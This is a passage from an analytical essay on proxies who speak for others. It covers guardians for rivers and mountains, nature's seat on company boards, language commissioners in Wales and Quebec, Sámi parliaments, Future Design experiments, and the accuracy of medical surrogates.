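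Taranaki Maunga, a volcano on the west coast, and its surrounding peaks followed in 2025. Its board has equal numbers of tribal and Crown appointees and handles conservation and planning on the mountain's behalf, according to FAOLEX's *Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act 2025* (2025). The tribes must also approve future management plans for the national park around it, according to Waatea News' *New Leadership for Taranaki Maunga Management* (2025).

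The first eight members took their seats in August 2025. Their chair, Liana Poutu, told 1News (*Taranaki Maunga finds its human voices*, 2025) that they were not there to speak for the tribes or for the Crown, and should set those affiliations aside. Burke said something similar to the voters of Bristol. Whether the members manage this will be easier to judge once the board votes on an issue that divides the tribes from the Crown.

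### A director for nature

Companies can appoint guardians without legislation. In 2022 Faith in Nature, a British maker of soap and shampoo, gave nature a seat on its board. A human proxy holds the seat and has the same vote as any other director, with support from a committee of environmental experts (Natural Products Online's *Faith in Nature legally appoints ‘Nature’ to board of directors*). The proxies came from Lawyers for Nature and the Earth Law Center, which had both helped design the seat (Earth Law Center's *Nature on the Board*).

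One vote cannot stop anything unless the other directors are evenly split. The proxy must also serve both nature and the company. The lawyer Simon Tilling pointed out in Steptoe's *The Guardian Quotes Simon Tilling on Company's Decision to Appoint Director* that a director for nature has the same legal duties as any other, including the duty to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members.

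In June 2024 the company relaunched its products, the first range that nature's proxy had helped develop and vote on from the start. According to Consumers International, its 500 ml bottles changed from recycled plastic to recycled aluminium. A company that sells to environmentally minded customers might have made this change without a proxy. Two sincere proxies could also disagree about it, if one cared most about litter and the other about the energy used to make a bottle.

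Faith In Nature's *Studying the effects of Nature on the Board* argues that giving nature a voice and a vote is itself the change. It compares nature's seat to that of Lettie Pate Whitehead, who joined Coca-Cola's board in 1934 as one of the first women to direct a major corporation. The comparison fails on the important point, because Whitehead cast her own vote, while a person has to vote on nature's behalf.

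The French digital services company Norsys created a similar seat in November 2024. Its representative can vote and must be consulted on strategic projects likely to affect the environment, according to IÉSEG's *Nature in the boardroom*. In both companies, the people who run the business chose to give nature a seat, so it is doubtful that the seat is a check on them.

### States that forbid guardians

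The American states of Florida, Ohio and Idaho, by contrast, have passed laws to stop their towns and counties from granting rights to nature (Debele, *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*). Utah followed in 2024, after campaigners had proposed a law recognising that the shrinking Great Salt Lake has a right to exist (Inside Climate News, *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement*).

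The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* forbids governmental entities from granting legal personhood to bodies of water, land, plants, animals or artificial intelligence, among other things. Its definition of a governmental entity includes courts, so a Utah judge could not grant personhood as the judges in Uttarakhand did. The definition also includes the legislature, although a later legislature could repeal the law.

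Under these bans, a state can still protect a lake through officials who answer to voters, which avoids the problem of a guardian nobody chose. But Utah's voters include the farmers and developers who use the water, and the lake has no lawyer of its own when officials side with them.

### When guardians disagree

One objection to open standing is that two people can sue in a river's name for opposite things, and the river can't dismiss either of them as a human client could. For example, one person may demand the removal of a weir so that salmon can pass, while another demands that it stay because a marsh has grown up behind it.

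Public disputes between two official guardians of the same river are hard to find. The closest case concerns the jambato, a toad that lives only around Angamarca in central Ecuador. Scientists declared it extinct in 2004 and rediscovered it in 2016. In January 2026, a campaign group called the Jambato Alliance got a court to halt work on a planned road that would connect isolated villages in the area.

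Jenny García Ruales and Andreas Gutmann describe the dispute in Verfassungsblog's *Jambato, the Harlequin Toad, the Plaintiff* (2026). The first court lifted its order within days, when the provincial government presented an environmental licence. On 7 March a second court upheld a challenge to the licence because the environment ministry had relied on inaccurate information from the province. Many residents wanted the road, and critics called the campaigners outsiders who did not care about local needs. The Alliance's director received threats, although she says the group does not oppose the road itself.

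The province's prefect, Lourdes Tibán, said that she worked for people and nature "on equal terms". She then proposed that the community find the toads and move them. The environment ministry, which also claimed to be looking after the toads, replied that moving them was not ecologically feasible.

Ecuador's courts also heard a case about a woolly monkey called Estrellita, which Morales Naranjo includes among the ten decisions of 2019 to 2022. Officials had taken the monkey from the home where it had lived for 18 years and put it in a zoo. Its owner went to court to seek the monkey's freedom, meaning permission to take it home. The monkey died before the first judge ruled.

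Defenders of guardianship reply that courts routinely deal with such disagreements. When parents separate, each may tell a judge that the child would be better off with them. The judge hears evidence, perhaps asks an independent guardian to report, and decides according to the child's interests. Nobody concludes from the parents' disagreement that children have no interests or should go unrepresented.

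This is a convincing answer about procedure, because a court can join rival suits, hear the ecologists and make a decision that binds everyone. The comparison with children is weaker when the judge has to work out what is best for the river. A judge can ask an older child, a younger one may grow up and say the judge was wrong, and most people agree on many things that harm children. With the weir, the judge can learn how many salmon would pass and how much marsh would dry out, but may then have only personal judgement to rely on in deciding whether the river is better off with or without the weir.

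The toad case shows how a court can avoid that question. The second court ruled mainly on whether the ministry had checked its facts, and did not decide how much risk to the toad was acceptable for the sake of a road. The ministry could issue a new licence if it had better information, and somebody would then have to make that decision.

### The cases nobody writes about

Los Cedros and the Atrato are famous cases, so they may not be typical. Rodríguez-Garavito and De Bona cite a count of 493 rights-of-nature proposals worldwide by January 2024, of which about three-quarters, or roughly 370 laws, rulings and declarations, were approved. IFLScience's *Mother Nature Has Legal Rights in Ecuador* describes a study of 14 high-profile cases, equivalent to fewer than one in 25 of those approved. Researchers are unlikely to study an ordinance that a town passed and forgot, so published cases probably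 overrepresent dramatic wins and failures.

Comparison sites are even rarer. Rodríguez-Garavito and De Bona think that without the ruling Los Cedros would in all likelihood have become a mine, as other forests have. They may well be right, since the permits already existed, but they did not follow a similar forest that had permits and no ruling. Los Cedros also had a research station, a supportive local government and a campaign that included celebrities. With that support, ordinary environmental law might have protected the forest for a while.

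As with the Whanganui, the lack of a comparison river also makes it hard to call the Atrato ruling a failure.

Ecuador is probably the best place to test properly whether winning in court protects a forest. A researcher could list every mining concession in its cloud forests on a given date, whether or not anyone had sued, and use satellite images to compare tree cover over the following ten years. This would show whether forests whose defenders won in court kept more of their trees than those whose defenders lost or never sued. It would not fully separate the effect of winning from the effect of having determined defenders, because determined defenders are more likely to win.

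## Representatives for languages and cultures

Unlike a river, the speakers of a language can correct the people who speak for them. In November 2025 campaigners protested against the strategy of the Welsh Language Commissioner, whose job is to promote Welsh. The campaign group Cymdeithas yr Iaith wrote in its own account, *Commissioner ‘has lost her way’*, that her new plan put far less emphasis on language rights.

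Living members of a language community or culture can choose their representative and remove one who misjudges them. They can also tell the representative what they value, which a river's trustee has to learn from other sources. But someone has to decide who is a member before the members can vote on anything.

Four designs give members very different amounts of control.

| | Who chooses | Main powers | Who must comply |
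|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh Language Commissioner | The First Minister of Wales | Sets standards, investigates, orders changes | Mostly public bodies |
| Quebec's Commissioner of the French Language | Two-thirds of the National Assembly | Monitors and recommends | Nobody, but the language law itself binds most people |
| Te Mātāwai (New Zealand) | Māori bodies choose 11 of 13 members | Funds language projects | Only those who take its money |
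| Sámi parliaments | Sámi voters | Distribute funds, negotiate with the state | Officials, who must consult or negotiate |

### Welsh standards and their critics

The First Minister appoints the Welsh Language Commissioner for seven years, and Welsh speakers do not vote on the appointment. Ministers write a list of standards, such as answering letters in Welsh, and the commissioner decides which of them each organisation must meet. If an organisation breaks one, the commissioner can order it to change its practice and fine it up to £5,000. The Future Generations Commissioner has neither power. The Welsh Language Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025-26* lists that office among the bodies due to be given standards to meet in 2026–27.

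The Welsh Language Commissioner's enforcement register for 2025–26 includes a complaint about fitness classes at a leisure centre on Anglesey. The tutor taught them in English, although the complainant said most of the class spoke Welsh. The commissioner found that the council had treated Welsh less favourably than English, and ordered it to plan how to offer classes in Welsh. Any preference the tutor or some of the class may have had for English made no difference under the standard.

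In another case, Coleg Gwent had stopped teaching A level Welsh, a course for students aged 16 to 18, at its Blaenau Gwent campus. The commissioner found that the college had made no conscientious effort to consider the effect on the language. The standard required the college to consider that effect but did not set how much weight to give it. The order required the college to write guidance and train its staff, but not to bring back the course.

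It is hard to tell whether the standards have produced more Welsh speakers. The 2021 census counted about 538,000, or 17.8 per cent of people aged three and over, down from 562,000 in 2011. A separate household survey has put the share at more than a quarter. The first standards took effect only in 2016. Most of the fall in the census was among children, whose parents usually answered for them, and the pandemic had kept many children out of school.

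The campaigners instead judge the commissioner by how often her office investigates complaints and takes enforcement action. In *Drakeford forcing Commissioner to mention rights* (2026), Cymdeithas yr Iaith says that her office investigated only 26 per cent of valid complaints in 2024–25 and imposed 66 enforcement actions that year, compared with 261 in 2021–22. The present commissioner, Efa Gruffudd Jones, took up the post in January 2023 (Gruffudd Jones, *Welsh Language Commissioner's 5-year report*, 2026).

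This is close to the kind of evidence needed to test for imposition, because successive commissioners worked under the same 2011 law. A fall of three-quarters may well reflect a difference between the commissioners. But the figures come from her critics, one investigation can lead to several enforcement actions, and the complaints may have changed.

Gruffudd Jones also has a practical reason for enforcing less. In *Cymdeithas yr Iaith says commissioner failing enforce Welsh language rights*, she explains that enforcement usually follows a failure, and that her aim is for Welsh speakers to receive their services. If helping organisations in advance produces more services, her disagreement with her critics is about what works and does not amount to imposition. The campaigners think she puts institutions ahead of speakers, which would make it a disagreement about values.

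The campaigners cannot vote the commissioner out, so they asked a minister to review her work. They also published letters in which an earlier minister, Mark Drakeford, had asked why her draft enforcement policy did not mention "rights". She proposed adding the word to her foreword, and it appeared in the final policy. On that occasion a minister was closer to the campaigners' position than the commissioner was, but speakers cannot ensure that a minister will take their side.

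### Quebec and the language of other people

The Welsh standards bind organisations, but Quebec's 1977 Charter of the French Language also limits the choices of individuals, including those who do not speak French. A 2022 law tightened the charter and created the Commissioner of the French Language. The premier proposes a candidate, and two-thirds of the National Assembly must approve. The commissioner studies the state of French, checks how public bodies apply the law and makes recommendations. A separate office deals with businesses that break the law. The first commissioner, Benoît Dubreuil, warned in 2024 that a rapid rise in temporary immigration was weakening French.

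A different commissioner might have chosen a different subject, but neither commissioner could have made anyone speak French. The objection that a taste is being imposed therefore applies to the law and the legislators who passed it, rather than to the commissioner.

One of the law's most disputed rules limits English-language colleges, which students attend between secondary school and university, to 17.5 per cent of all college students in the province. Applicants with a right to English schooling have priority, so the cap mainly affects French speakers and immigrants who want to study in English.

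A French-speaking seventeen-year-old in Montreal who loses a place this way would probably have gone on speaking French at home if she had kept it. The law overrides her preference for the sake of a community she belongs to, whether or not she wants protection from English. French is also not close to dying out in Quebec, since nearly 94 per cent of residents could hold a conversation in it at the 2021 census.

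A more worrying figure is the share of Quebecers who speak mainly French at home, which fell from 79 to 77.5 per cent in five years. Whether that fall is a loss depends on one's view of what kind of society Quebec should be, since a family that speaks Arabic at home and French at work lowers the share without weakening French as the province's common language.

The 2022 law also burdens people who never shared that view. Leaders of the Mohawk community of Kahnawake, where more people speak English than French, objected to it. Their own language is far more endangered than French. The legislature also used a clause in the Canadian constitution that protects a law from challenge under many constitutional rights, so dissenters lost a remedy that a minority would normally have against a majority's preferences.

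Defenders reply that without protection, the majority's habits displace a minority language, whatever people prefer. Suppose everyone in a town speaks the majority language, and four in five also speak the minority one. If five people meet at random and want a language they all understand, the chance that all five speak the minority language is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The other two-thirds of meetings take place in the majority language, even if most of the people there would prefer the minority one. Parents who notice this have less reason to pass the minority language on, so a smaller share of the next generation speaks it.

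A language can decline in this way even if nobody dislikes it. On Anglesey, an exercise class was held in English, although most people in it reportedly spoke Welsh.

Quebec fits the example less well than Wales, because about half its people do not speak English and others have to use French with them. French speakers are a majority in Quebec but a small minority in North America, and much of the pressure to use English comes from outside the province, through head offices in Toronto, American software and customers across the continent.

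The reply works better for some rules than for others. In 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down Quebec's ban on commercial signs in languages other than French, but accepted that the province could require French to be the most prominent. A prominence requirement changes a habit but still lets a shopkeeper add English. It also fits Dworkin's idea of protecting a culture's structure while leaving people to choose within it.

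The college cap removes an option, so its defenders need evidence that studying in English leads French speakers to give up French later. Graduates of English colleges work in English more often, but many of them chose an English college because they already planned to work in English. The census does not yet measure the cap's effects, because the 2021 count came before the cap.

### Paying for Māori at home

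Te Mātāwai, a Māori-language body that New Zealand created by law in 2016, funds language projects and has a say in who runs Māori broadcasting. It cannot compel anyone to use Māori. Groups of tribes choose seven of its 13 members, Māori-language organisations choose four, and the minister for Māori development appoints the other two.

Te Mātāwai's main choice has been to give priority in its strategy to homes and communities where children can grow up speaking Māori. Under a separate strategy, the government aims for a million people to speak at least basic Māori by 2040. An office worker who learns simple conversation counts towards the million but does little to help children grow up with the language. Because money is limited, some adults who want lessons may get less help than they would like, including Māori who grew up without the language.

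An outside trustee would have little standing to tell those adults to wait. Te Mātāwai's members have more standing, since most of them answer to Māori bodies that can replace them. But an individual learner has no direct vote and may have little influence in a tribe's organisation.

The 2023 census counted about 214,000 people who said they could hold an everyday conversation in Māori, 15 per cent more than in 2018. Schools, television and changing attitudes probably all contributed to the increase. The total combines children who learned Māori from their parents with adults who took it up later, so it is a poor measure of progress towards Te Mātāwai's main aim.

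### Parliaments elected by the people they speak for

The Sámi are an Indigenous people whose homeland extends across northern Norway, Sweden and Finland into Russia. In the three Nordic countries, they elect parliaments that distribute funds for language and culture and represent Sámi interests to the state, but do not pass laws. Sweden's Sámi parliament is also a government agency, so it may have to carry out policies its members oppose.

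Finland changed its rules on the Sámi Parliament in 2025 with *Laki saamelaiskäräjistä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2025). Officials must negotiate with the parliament on matters that particularly affect the Sámi, such as land use, mining and teaching in Sámi languages, and must aim for agreement or the parliament's consent. Ihmisoikeuskeskus (2025), Finland's human rights centre, pointed out that this does not amount to a veto. Voters can also press their own representatives, because any 250 of them may put a proposal to the parliament.

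Even when a representative body is elected, someone must decide how much weight each group of voters gets. Euronews (2023) reported that most of Finland's Sámi, and most of the voters among them, now live outside the homeland. Yet the new law reserves at least 13 of the Sámi Parliament's 21 seats for the homeland, one more than before, which leaves at most eight for Sámi living elsewhere. People are most likely to hear Sámi in a shop or herd reindeer in the homeland, which is a reason to give its residents more influence. A Sámi voter in Helsinki may still feel that the rule gives the culture of the north priority over the people who left.

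Only 41.3 per cent of the city voters took part in the election before 2023, according to Euronews. The seat rule, distance or lack of interest could explain this. Norway's register grew from 16,958 adults in 2017, according to newsinenglish.no's *Sami election can win more voters*, to more than 20,000 by 2021. Registration is voluntary, so the increase may mean that more people feel able to call themselves Sámi, but it is not evidence that more of them speak the language.

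### Who may vote in Finland

In all three countries, a voter must identify as Sámi and have another link to the Sámi people. Norway accepts a link through language or family, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 Norwegian Sámi parliamentary election*. In Sweden, the Sámi parliament's electoral board draws up the electoral roll, but a state county board decides appeals (Swedish Election Authority, *Elections to the Sami Parliament*, 2026).

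Under Finland's 1995 law, people could show a link to the Sámi through language or through an ancestor listed in old tax, land or population records as a "Lapp", an outdated name for the Sámi. The Sámi Parliament never accepted the second route, saying that such a listing indicated a livelihood, not ethnicity. The Supreme Administrative Court made the final decision, and after what it called an overall consideration of each case, it admitted people whom the parliament's bodies had rejected.

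The Saami Council argues in *Finland renews human rights violations by forcing non-Sámi people into the Sámi* that a Finnish court is not competent to decide who is Sámi, and cites two UN committees that found against Finland. Because the Sámi electorate is small, the majority can influence who speaks for the minority if its judges can add voters.

Before the October 2023 election, the parliament's election board left nearly 70 people off the roll despite final court decisions in their favour. The Barents Observer's *Finnish Court annuls 2023 Sámi elections* gives the number as 72. The group's right to define itself conflicted with individuals' wish to belong and vote. The court annulled the election because the omissions had probably affected the result, and ordered a new one for 2024.

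Two of the people whom the court restored, Paavo Riihitammela and Kari Kyrö, stood as candidates and opposed making language the test. "Language alone does not define a person's identity," Riihitammela said in The Barents Observer's *Sámi Parliament repeat election started*. Some Forest Sámi communities in Finland lost their language in the nineteenth century, so a language test may exclude people because their families gave it up early under pressure. Defenders of the test can answer that a distant ancestor in a tax register is weak evidence of belonging to a living community, and that many Finns in the north could probably find such an ancestor.

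A vote among the Sámi cannot settle this, because someone would first have to decide who could vote. The Sámi Parliament's 15 to 3 vote for reform in November 2022 is useful evidence of opinion. The other side was not excluded, since Kyrö was a member at the time, but the majority was still elected using a disputed electoral roll.

Finland's national parliament passed the reform by 150 votes to 27 in June 2025, and it took effect that August. The reform removed the link through the old records and extended the language test by a generation. Voters must now have learned Sámi as their first language, have a parent, grandparent or great-grandparent who did, or have a parent on the roll for an election in 2027 or later. Nobody therefore qualifies merely because a court admitted their parent before then.

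Appeals go to a new independent board. The government appoints it on the Sámi Parliament's proposal, and two of its four members must have the qualifications of a judge. A further appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court requires that court's permission.

The dispute continued after the reform. In January 2026 Deputy-Ombudsman Maija Sakslin found that the 2023 exclusions were unlawful, but considered them less blameworthy because the boards had relied on international human rights bodies. Her formal reprimands were for the failure to hand over documents, according to the Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Reprimands to the Sámi Parliament and its Executive Board and legal secretary* (2026). She also asked the justice ministry to consider how to protect the status and culture of the Forest Sámi and Inari Sámi.

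Katermaa (2026) reported in *Anni Koivisto luopuu saamelaiskäräjien jäsenyydestään* that a member resigned in August to take a job with the parliament, and that Riihitammela took the seat. The parliament had previously left him off its roll.

Applications for the 2027 roll closed on 30 September 2026. People on the 2024 roll did not need to apply, but they will stay on the roll only if they meet the new conditions, according to the application form, Saamelaiskäräjät's *Hakemus merkitsemisestä vuoden 2027 saamelaiskäräjävaalien vaaliluetteloon* (2026). The election board has until 31 December to confirm the roll, and voting ends on 3 October 2027. Until the board confirms the roll and any appeals end, it will be uncertain how many of the people the court admitted can still vote.

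### Less imposition, less reach

The Sámi parliaments do best on the test for imposition. If the members elected in 2027 take a different position on mining from the current ones, it will be because Sámi voters chose different people based on their own values. The weak point is the electoral roll, since a board that wrongly excludes people from it helps choose who will judge the parliament. More exact criteria and an independent appeals board should reduce that risk, although whoever writes the criteria still decides whose values count.

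Te Mātāwai comes close, and it imposes less on outsiders because nobody has to accept its grants. In Wales, the written standards give the commissioner less discretion in deciding whether a breach occurred than in choosing which complaints to pursue. Quebec's commissioner imposes very little, but only because legislators have already made the requirements compulsory.

An elected body protects a culture only as far as its present members want, and only where others will listen. In 2024 Finland abolished an allowance for adult students that had been important for learning Sámi languages and training Sámi-speaking staff. The Sámi Parliament's president, Pirita Näkkäläjärvi, said that nobody had assessed the effect on the Sámi, according to Demokraatti's *Kun tuki loppui, se näkyi heti meillä* (2026). In June 2026 the Sámi Parliament asked for a replacement in its first report to the national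 parliament under the new law, but it cannot require one. The Welsh commissioner, by contrast, can give orders to councils, and gave one after a single complaint about a fitness class.

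## Experiments with people who stand in for others

The effect of a real trustee is hard to measure. Wales put all its councils under the same law at once, and nobody can rerun the Los Cedros case without the lawsuit. In an experiment, researchers can give some groups a proxy and others none. They can also test whether a proxy is accurate if they can ask the person represented.

The best-known experiments come from Future Design, a research programme that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo began in Japan. Some participants play an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate with the others. Saijo (2019) recalls in *Future Design* that he first called these players a "Ministry of the Future". He then learned in conversation that the Iroquois were said to judge decisions from the viewpoint of the seventh generation to come.

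### A choice that leaves less for the next group

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the idea on 210 students at Kochi University of Technology. They divided the students into groups of three and arranged the groups in chains, with each group representing a generation. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two options and share out the money.

Option A paid the first group 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. If the group chose A, both amounts fell by 900 yen for every later group in the chain. If it chose B, the next group faced the same choice. Five groups that all chose A would receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, or 9,000 in total, while five that all chose B would receive 13,500 in total. Later groups had no way to reward or punish earlier ones, so a group that cared only about its own money would choose A.

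In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group drew a card telling them to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This proxy had no special powers and shared in the group's money like anyone else, so a proxy who persuaded the group usually lost money as a result. Of the 35 groups with a proxy, 21 (60 per cent) chose B, compared with 7 of the 25 groups (28 per cent) without one.

The proxies seem to have changed other people's minds. In groups with a proxy, 54 per cent of the ordinary members favoured B by the end of the discussion, compared with 28 per cent of the members in groups without one.

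A questionnaire also identified which students were "prosocial", meaning inclined to share equally with a stranger. In groups where all three members were prosocial, the proxy made little difference. Of these groups, 8 of 14 with a proxy chose B, compared with 7 of 16 without one. Among the remaining groups, 13 of 21 with a proxy chose B, compared with none of the 9 without one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a proxy has the most effect when the other group members are not already inclined to share.

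Some proxies did not argue for the future to the end. Of the 33 whose final view the researchers could classify, 10 favoured A, although all had the same instructions and table of payments. The test for imposition is meant to detect such differences between trustees. But these proxies had money at stake, so the split may reflect greed as much as disagreement about what later groups were owed.

Kamijo and colleagues warn that Japanese students may have done what they thought their professors wanted, and that the effect could be weaker in a less deferential society. The students could also see the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room. Because each group knew what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, the 60 decisions are weaker evidence than 60 independent ones.

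### Results from other countries

In Nepal the proxy made no clear difference. Timilsina, Kotani and colleagues (2019), in *Accountability as a resolution for intergenerational sustainability dilemma*, ran the game with 154 groups of city residents from a range of occupations. The sustainable option was chosen by 64 per cent of groups without a proxy and 70 per cent of groups with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Generosity was already common, which left less room for improvement. The instructions were also milder, since the proxy was told to consider the present group as well as later ones.

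A third set of Nepali groups had no proxy but had to write down their reasons, along with advice, for the next group to read. In this set, 85 per cent of groups chose the sustainable option. Having to explain a decision to the people it affects may encourage sustainable choices more than having someone speak for them, although the difference between these groups and those with a proxy was only of borderline statistical significance. Future-generations offices similarly require ministers to publish reasons, though the ministers write for living readers.

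*Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* describes a field experiment in Bangladesh. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), who review earlier work in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, report that a proxy had a marked effect in the countryside but little in the city. They also mention an experiment in which imagining future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

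Kuo and colleagues had more success with a 2021 survey of 950 people in Taiwan. They asked a random half to imagine taking a time machine to 2050, describe what they found, and return as "a representative for future generations". Everyone then compared four carbon taxes with no tax. Those who had made the imaginary trip were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to choose each tax.

The other half did no comparable exercise, so some of the difference may come from spending several minutes writing about the environment, whoever the writer was supposed to represent. The choice also cost respondents nothing, since they all got the same shopping voucher whatever they picked.

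These respondents acted as proxies themselves instead of listening to one. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, used a similar method with one player per generation. Each player first made requests from the next generation's point of view and then decided as themselves, which made them about 16 per cent more likely to choose the sustainable option. Even a simple reminder may help. Testori (2026), in *When money is not enough*, reports two experiments with more than 2,000 people in total. Knowing that a later generation would bear the consequences made participants more likely to choose sustainably. If much of a proxy's effect comes from reminding people that successors exist, a government could get some of that effect from a well-designed form that does the same.

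The reminder works less well when the successors seem foreign. In two experiments with more than 3,000 people, *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* found that players made more sustainable choices when the benefits would go to future members of their own group, and more selfish ones when outsiders would benefit. In one experiment, the groups were Japanese and Chinese nationals. A commissioner who speaks for a country's own descendants will probably persuade people more easily than one who speaks for everybody's.

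### An extra vote, or a binding one

A government could represent future generations by giving some voters an extra ballot to cast on their behalf. In *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation*, Kamijo, Hizen and colleagues (2019) had two people vote on how to divide money among themselves and a third person, who represented the future and could not vote. Giving one of the two voters an extra ballot to cast for the third person did not lead to fairer divisions. Some voters used the extra ballot for their own benefit. Others, who had voted for an equal split when each voter had one ballot, switched to the selfish option when the other voter had two.

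Katsuki and Hizen (2020), in *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, added extra votes to the Kochi game. Their 144 students voted separately, without discussing the choice. A computer then combined the votes into millions of random chains of six groups.

| Voting rule | Chains in which at least three of six groups chose B |
|---|---|
| One vote each | 1% |
| One member has an extra vote for later groups | 7% |
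| Every member has an extra vote for later groups | 11% |

The extra votes helped only a little. The proxies in the original game had no more say than the other players, yet achieved far more. Discussion may have given them a chance to persuade the others, or people may find it harder to be selfish face to face.

Under a different rule, voting protected later players without a proxy. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave groups of five a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance that another group would follow.

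When members decided individually, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were still full, and none survived to the fourth. In another 20 games, each member proposed an amount and everyone had to take the median, the middle of the five proposals. All 20 pools lasted until the game ended.

Voting protected the pool largely because every member took the median of the amounts voted for. Suppose three members want 10 units each and two want 20. Acting separately, they take 70 and destroy the pool. Under the voting rule each takes the median of 10, so the group takes 50 and the pool refills. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did, and the share of cooperative players rose to 88 per cent.

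The pools usually failed when the vote bound only three members and left the other two free to ignore it. In simulations based on the players' real choices, 84 per cent of pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 per cent when it bound only three.

In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the experiment online with 415 people and a stricter limit of 40 units. Groups left the pool intact 87.5 per cent of the time with voting and 16.7 per cent without. The results were similar when players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50, which is closer to what managers of a real fishery face.

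Voting did much better here than in Kochi, probably because the two groups of players wanted different things to begin with. A median vote follows the majority, and most of Hauser's players were willing to leave enough for others, while most of the Kochi students, left to themselves, preferred option A. The damage also differed, since overuse wiped out Hauser's whole pool, while a selfish choice in Kochi cost each later group 900 yen.

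If most people already care about their successors, a binding rule may protect those successors better than a trustee with no power over the minority who don't. A proxy can help when most people don't care, because a vote will reflect that indifference.

### From the laboratory to Yahaba

Saijo's group took the method to Yahaba, a small town in northern Japan, for what he calls the first practical use of Future Design. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes how residents worked on a long-term plan for the town, looking ahead to 2060. Some spoke as themselves and others as people living in 2060, and the two groups then negotiated. Those who spoke as themselves tended to start from the town's current problems, while the imaginary residents of 2060 were more willing to propose large changes.

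The Yahaba experiment shows that ordinary residents can play the part of people living in 2060 and that doing so affects what they propose. It is much weaker evidence that the proposals were better for the people of 2060, because the participants had to invent the wishes they were defending. One participant might have believed that the town's future lay in farming and another that it lay in commuting, and both could have spoken sincerely as residents of 2060.

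In the Kochi game, the proxies knew what later groups wanted, which was more yen, and a printed table showed how much each choice would leave them. The proxy's job was to care about that amount and argue for it. Because the game specified these interests, the valley's two river trustees would have had nothing to disagree about. In terms of Setälä's distinction, the games test a remedy for neglecting future people but barely test the risk of misrepresenting them.

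A better game could include the risk that a proxy misjudges what successors want, which cannot happen when everyone is playing for yen. The experimenter might let each group choose whether its successors receive concert tickets or book tokens, with a proxy arguing for what the successors would like. The successors could then say whether the proxy was right. A persuasive proxy who guessed wrong would leave them worse off than if they had no proxy.

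### How well relatives know what patients want

Medical researchers already test how well one person can speak for another. When a patient cannot communicate, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen, and the relative may have to answer without instructions. Researchers can't check that answer with an unconscious patient, so they study people who are still well. Each person says whether they would want, for example, a ventilator after a severe stroke, and a relative separately predicts their answer.

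In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how well proxies predict patients' treatment choices. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, and more than nine in ten scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. Proxies predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds that they were right 79 per cent of the time about treatment in the patient's current health, but only 58 per cent of the time in scenarios involving dementia.

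The stand-ins in these experiments were mostly close relatives, predicting the wishes of someone they had known for years. They were less accurate when they had to imagine that person in an unfamiliar condition. A trustee for people who will live a century from now has to imagine the people as well as their condition.

The review found that proxies patients had chosen did no better than those the law would assign. Talking about the subject beforehand did not reliably help either. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which such conversations made proxies less likely to say "I don't know" but not clearly more accurate. Consulting people can therefore increase proxies' confidence more than their knowledge.

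The evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a more recent review, found that proxies' accuracy ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. It includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with much better predictions. In another study it covers, proxies did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a member of the research team. Structured conversations may improve proxies' predictions even when casual ones do not.

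A high accuracy score does not necessarily show that proxies know what the people they represent want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and proxies about treatment for a stroke. The proxies were right 96 per cent of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so answering "yes" every time would have been right in 97.5 per cent of cases. The proxies identified only one of the five patients who refused the drug. Across the study's four scenarios, agreement was little or no better than chance once the researchers allowed for how common each answer was.

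Trustees can look accurate in the same way. A commissioner who says that future people will want clean water is almost certainly right, but anyone could predict that. Skill at predicting what people want matters more where they differ, as patients do about long-term life support.

### Errors that resemble the proxy

When proxies are wrong, they often give the answer they would have given for themselves, which psychologists call projection. In *Projection in Surrogate Decisions about Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (2001), Angela Fagerlin and colleagues asked proxies both what the other person would want and what they themselves would want in the same situation. One of their two studies paired 60 students with a parent, and the other paired 361 elderly patients with the proxy each had chosen. The predictions matched the proxies' own wishes more closely than the wishes they were meant to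 predict.

Projection can be reasonable because members of a family often want similar things. Fagerlin and colleagues found that proxies who assumed the other person agreed with them were right more often than those who assumed the opposite. But projection is less reliable the less alike the two parties are. A trustee who loves wetlands has some reason to think a great-grandchild will love them too, but no comparable reason to attribute that feeling to the wetland.

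Projection also makes imposition harder to detect. A proxy who projects does not knowingly put their own values first, and may sincerely report having set them aside. Comparing the proxy's own preferences with their predictions might reveal the projection, but an interview would not.

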